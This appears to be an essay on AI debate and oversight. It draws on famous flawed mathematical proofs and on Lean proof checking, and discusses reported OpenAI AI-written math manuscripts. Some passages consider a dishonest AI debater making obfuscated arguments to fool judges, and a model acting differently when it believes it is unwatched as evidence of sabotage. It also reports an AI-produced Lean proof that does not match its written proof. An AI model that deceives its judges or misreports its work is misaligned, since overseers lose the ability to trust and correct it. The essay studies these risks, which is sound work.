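### A false theorem with no known mistake

Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov announced the theorem in a short note in 1990 and published the full 18-page proof in 1991, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's list of Voevodsky's publications, though he later gave the year as 1989. They claimed that a certain kind of algebra could describe the shape of any space, counting spaces as the same shape if they differ only by stretching and squashing. The algebra has points, arrows between points (paths), arrows between those arrows (deformations of one path into another), and so on upwards, with exact rules for combining the arrows.

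Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* (1998), argued that this algebra cannot describe even an ordinary sphere. The central idea takes only a few lines. Take deformations that begin and end with the path that stays at one point. There are two ways to combine them, one after the other (a ∘ b) and side by side (a · b), and there is a deformation e that changes nothing. The exact rules include

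(a · b) ∘ (c · d) = (a ∘ c) · (b ∘ d).

Inserting e in two different ways gives

a ∘ b = (a · e) ∘ (e · b) = (a ∘ e) · (e ∘ b) = a · b

a ∘ b = (e · a) ∘ (b · e) = (e ∘ b) · (a ∘ e) = b · a.

So a · b always equals b · a. On a real sphere, changing the order takes a further deformation, and these deformations carry information about the sphere's shape. An algebra in which the order never matters cannot represent that information.

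Simpson showed that two propositions in the 1991 proof together contradicted a later corollary, but he did not say which step was wrong. He suspected that the trouble came from elements like e, which he thought the paper did not treat clearly. He was in much the same position as the honest debater in the RSA-2048 example.

Voevodsky wrote in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (Institute for Advanced Study newsletter, summer 2014) that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. He was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

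He blamed the delay on two things. The first was that Simpson could not show where the mistake was, so it was unclear whether the original proof or his counterexample was wrong. (A later paper, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, reports that Simpson concluded only that one of the two papers must contain an error.) The second was that mathematicians rely heavily on trust, and by 1998 the proof's two authors had strong reputations. Other researchers had doubts and did not use the theorem, but nobody came forward to challenge them.

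According to Nautilus, Voevodsky went through the details for years without much progress and remained convinced the result was right. The proof was short, he had helped write it, and he had Simpson's argument that it must contain a flaw. He does not say in his article what finally changed his mind. As an author, he had reason to hope there was no flaw, so an equally able person with no stake in the result might have done better.

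Yet other experts did not quickly find the mistake either. Henry (2017), in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category*, wrote that mathematicians largely accepted Simpson's conclusion but that, as far as he knew, it was still unclear where the original proof went wrong. The proof uses diagrams of arrows that must not contain loops, and the proof of Lemma 3.4 seems to assume that gluing such diagrams together is always allowed. Henry gave examples of loop-free diagrams that form a loop when glued together. He said only that this "might be one of the problems", and the Institute for Advanced Study list now includes a warning that the error "probably lies" there. A follow-up paper, *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), describes the main problem as an underestimate of how complicated such diagrams can be.

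Simpson's guess about the cause was only partly right. One of the failures that Henry found does involve elements like e, but another remains when they are removed from the theory. Being right that an argument fails is apparently a different skill from sensing where it fails, and a judge would need the second skill to choose the right branch of an argument tree.

The case is still easier than an obfuscated argument in one respect, because a reader can check Simpson's disproof without finding the mistake in the other paper. An honest debater with a disproof like that could ask the judge to rule on the disproof instead. A more capable judge would then be useful for deciding which of two conflicting arguments was more reliable. Voevodsky had the mathematical ability to do this, but he still chose the wrong argument.

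### Mistakes that nobody was looking for

Another of Voevodsky's mistakes was in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the foundation for his later work. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only in 1999–2000, because Pierre Deligne took notes on his lectures at the Institute for Advanced Study and checked every step. He could not save the lemma, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all the applications. The corrected argument appeared in 2006.

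Deligne is also a Fields medallist, so the case does not separate the effect of ability from that of effort. But the seminars had been full of specialists who, as far as we know, had not gone through the whole argument line by line. Voevodsky thought that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct. An AI debater could do this checking without getting bored, and an ordinary judge might then only need to confirm the error the debater found.

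Another of Voevodsky's examples concerns how much an expert can take in at once. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published an important paper, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The replacement proof expanded one paragraph into thirty pages. It became public in 1993, and mathematicians took many more years to accept it. The new proof relied on an older result by Mark Spivakovsky. He had meanwhile announced a proof of a different conjecture, and people believed the proof for several years before someone found a mistake.

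Bloch's paragraph is a warning about judges who save time by taking larger steps, because a large step can hide an error in something that looks too obvious to check.

### Kempe, Wiles, Hales and Mochizuki

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. His method freed a colour for one more country by swapping two colours along a chain of connected countries. In the hardest case he made two swaps at once. Each swap works on its own, but one can break the condition that the other relies on. In 1890 Percy Heawood refuted the proof by drawing a map where this happens. The likely mistake in the 1991 paper is also an invalid combination of legitimate parts. A judge who examined only the parts would have found nothing wrong in either proof.

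Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. So a judge in 1890 who took Heawood's discovery as evidence that some map needs five colours would have been wrong.

Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Nicholas Katz, one of the referees, went through part of the manuscript and sent Wiles questions whenever he could not follow a step. Wiles answered them until he reached one he could not answer, and by the autumn he knew the proof had a serious gap. He and Richard Taylor repaired it in September 1994, and the proof appeared in 1995.

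Katz's questions worked much as a good debate should. By asking for more detail until Wiles could supply it or had to admit that he couldn't, Katz could find an error without knowing in advance that a step was wrong. Wiles was honest and wanted to find any mistake, but a dishonest debater would have answered the last question with another plausible claim.

Referees spent several years checking Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with a large amount of computer calculation. The referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. A journal published the proof in 2005, and a project led by Hales finished checking every step with software in 2014.

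The referees turned out to be right. They took years to become 99% confident in a whole proof, while Barnes and Christiano found that judges in debate often needed to be at least that confident about a single step. Even if judges were perfectly calibrated, about one in every hundred arguments they approved at 99% confidence would be bad. That error rate might be acceptable in mathematics but not in deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system.

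Leading mathematicians may still disagree about a proof after critics have identified the step they think fails. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four long papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture in number theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with him in Kyoto in 2018, and then wrote that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap they did not think he could fix. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory by treating distinct objects as the same. A journal based at his own institute published the papers in 2021, and Scholze repeated the objection in a review that year.

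Scholze is also a Fields medallist, so there is no obviously abler judge to settle the dispute. In a debate, Corollary 3.12 would still be too large to count as a single step. The two sides would have to split it until they reached a claim that both could recognise as right or wrong, and their discussions did not reach such a claim.

| Proof | Made public | Someone showed that it failed | Someone named the faulty place |
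|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe | 1879 | 1890 | 1890 |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky | 1990–91 | 1998 | By 2017, as a probable location |
| Voevodsky's lemma | About 1993 | 1999–2000 | 1999–2000 |
| Wiles | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| Mochizuki | 2012 | 2018, which he disputes | 2018, which he disputes |

In most rows the last two dates are the same, because people usually learn that a proof is wrong by finding the mistake. Only Simpson knew that something was wrong without being able to say what. The other cases are closer to ordinary errors, where the main difficulty is getting a competent person to look in the right place.

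We cannot use the list to estimate how often able judges fail, because it contains famous cases and leaves out every flaw that nobody has discovered. It also has no comparison group of less able mathematicians who read the same proofs with the same care. The studies that planted errors in medical papers also lacked a comparison group of less able readers.

Kempe and Voevodsky also made their mistakes by accident, whereas someone building an obfuscated argument would choose flaws that are hard to find. But authors remove the mistakes they notice before publishing, so even accidental errors in published proofs tend to be ones that the author, and people who think like the author, would miss.

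### What a proof checker does

Voevodsky's mistakes made him doubt that people could keep higher-dimensional mathematics free of errors, and he began using software to check his proofs. By his account, Hales and Simpson were among the few mathematicians already trying to advance such software when he started looking for it.

Lean, a widely used example, is a programming language in which a person or an AI writes a mathematical statement together with its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from fixed rules. The author can use results that Lean has already checked, but cannot leave a step to the reader or rely on a good reputation. To write his proof in Lean, Kempe would have had to show that the second colour swap was still possible after the first, and Lean would have rejected the proof because he could not.

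The checker goes through every step without needing to understand the subject or getting tired, so it will find one false step among a million. It does not accept "very probably true" as proof of a step. An obfuscated argument for a false conclusion therefore cannot pass, because its author would have to prove every step, which is impossible as long as the underlying axioms are consistent and the kernel has no bugs.

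Like doubly-efficient debate, the method is limited because someone must write out the whole argument. Until recently this took people an enormous amount of work, but AI systems can now do much of it. A long honest proof can then win even when the argument is fragile, which the other debate rules could not ensure.

Voevodsky divided any foundation for mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check, a meaning that people can grasp, and a way of translating mathematical ideas into the language. A proof checker handles only the first, so a human judge still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant.

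Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that no item in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so Lean would accept a proof that it does. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

A person needs some understanding to notice what is missing from the statement, and a more capable judge might notice more. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, although the definitions behind it can be long. If an AI critic points out that the empty list satisfies the statement, an ordinary judge can easily see the problem.

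### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis.

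OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but that counts only problems found almost immediately.

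The evidence since then is incomplete. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, who expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof. Mathematicians have also found mistakes that invalidated the conclusions of other manuscripts, and OpenAI has corrected these.

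Expert attention is scarce. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area and thought seven were relevant, but only one of those had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Another mathematician said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them. More capable readers might get through more of this material, but clearer writing would help every reader. A Lean proof also lets people trust a result before anyone has understood why it is true.

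A Lean proof does not show that the written proof published with it is correct. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

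Mathematicians may be able to rely on the theorem even if the paper's written proof contains a mistake. But someone who reads the paper to learn how the proof works is reading an argument that the software has not checked. This could matter more in safety research, where people may act on the written explanation as well as the conclusion.

OpenAI has gone back to human judges for at least one very long proof. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they have said they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Hales's referees took years to do a comparable job.

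### Claims that nobody can write in Lean

Most claims in alignment research have no agreed formal statement. To write "this training method is safe" in Lean, someone would have to define the model, the situations it might face and what counts as harm. A definition simple enough to prove anything about could easily leave out the behaviour people were worried about.

A proof checker such as Lean might have caught the error that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct in their main theorem about prover-estimator debate. But it could not determine whether two models that a company has trained meet the theorem's assumption that the estimator has all the knowledge the prover has.

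Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope to leave fragile arguments to software, but software could handle only part of an AI's report on an experiment. It might prove that a program correctly calculates how often a model's answers changed when the model believed nobody was watching. The judge would still have to decide whether that number is a good measure of the model's willingness to sabotage research, and the argument that it is may be as fragile as a proof.
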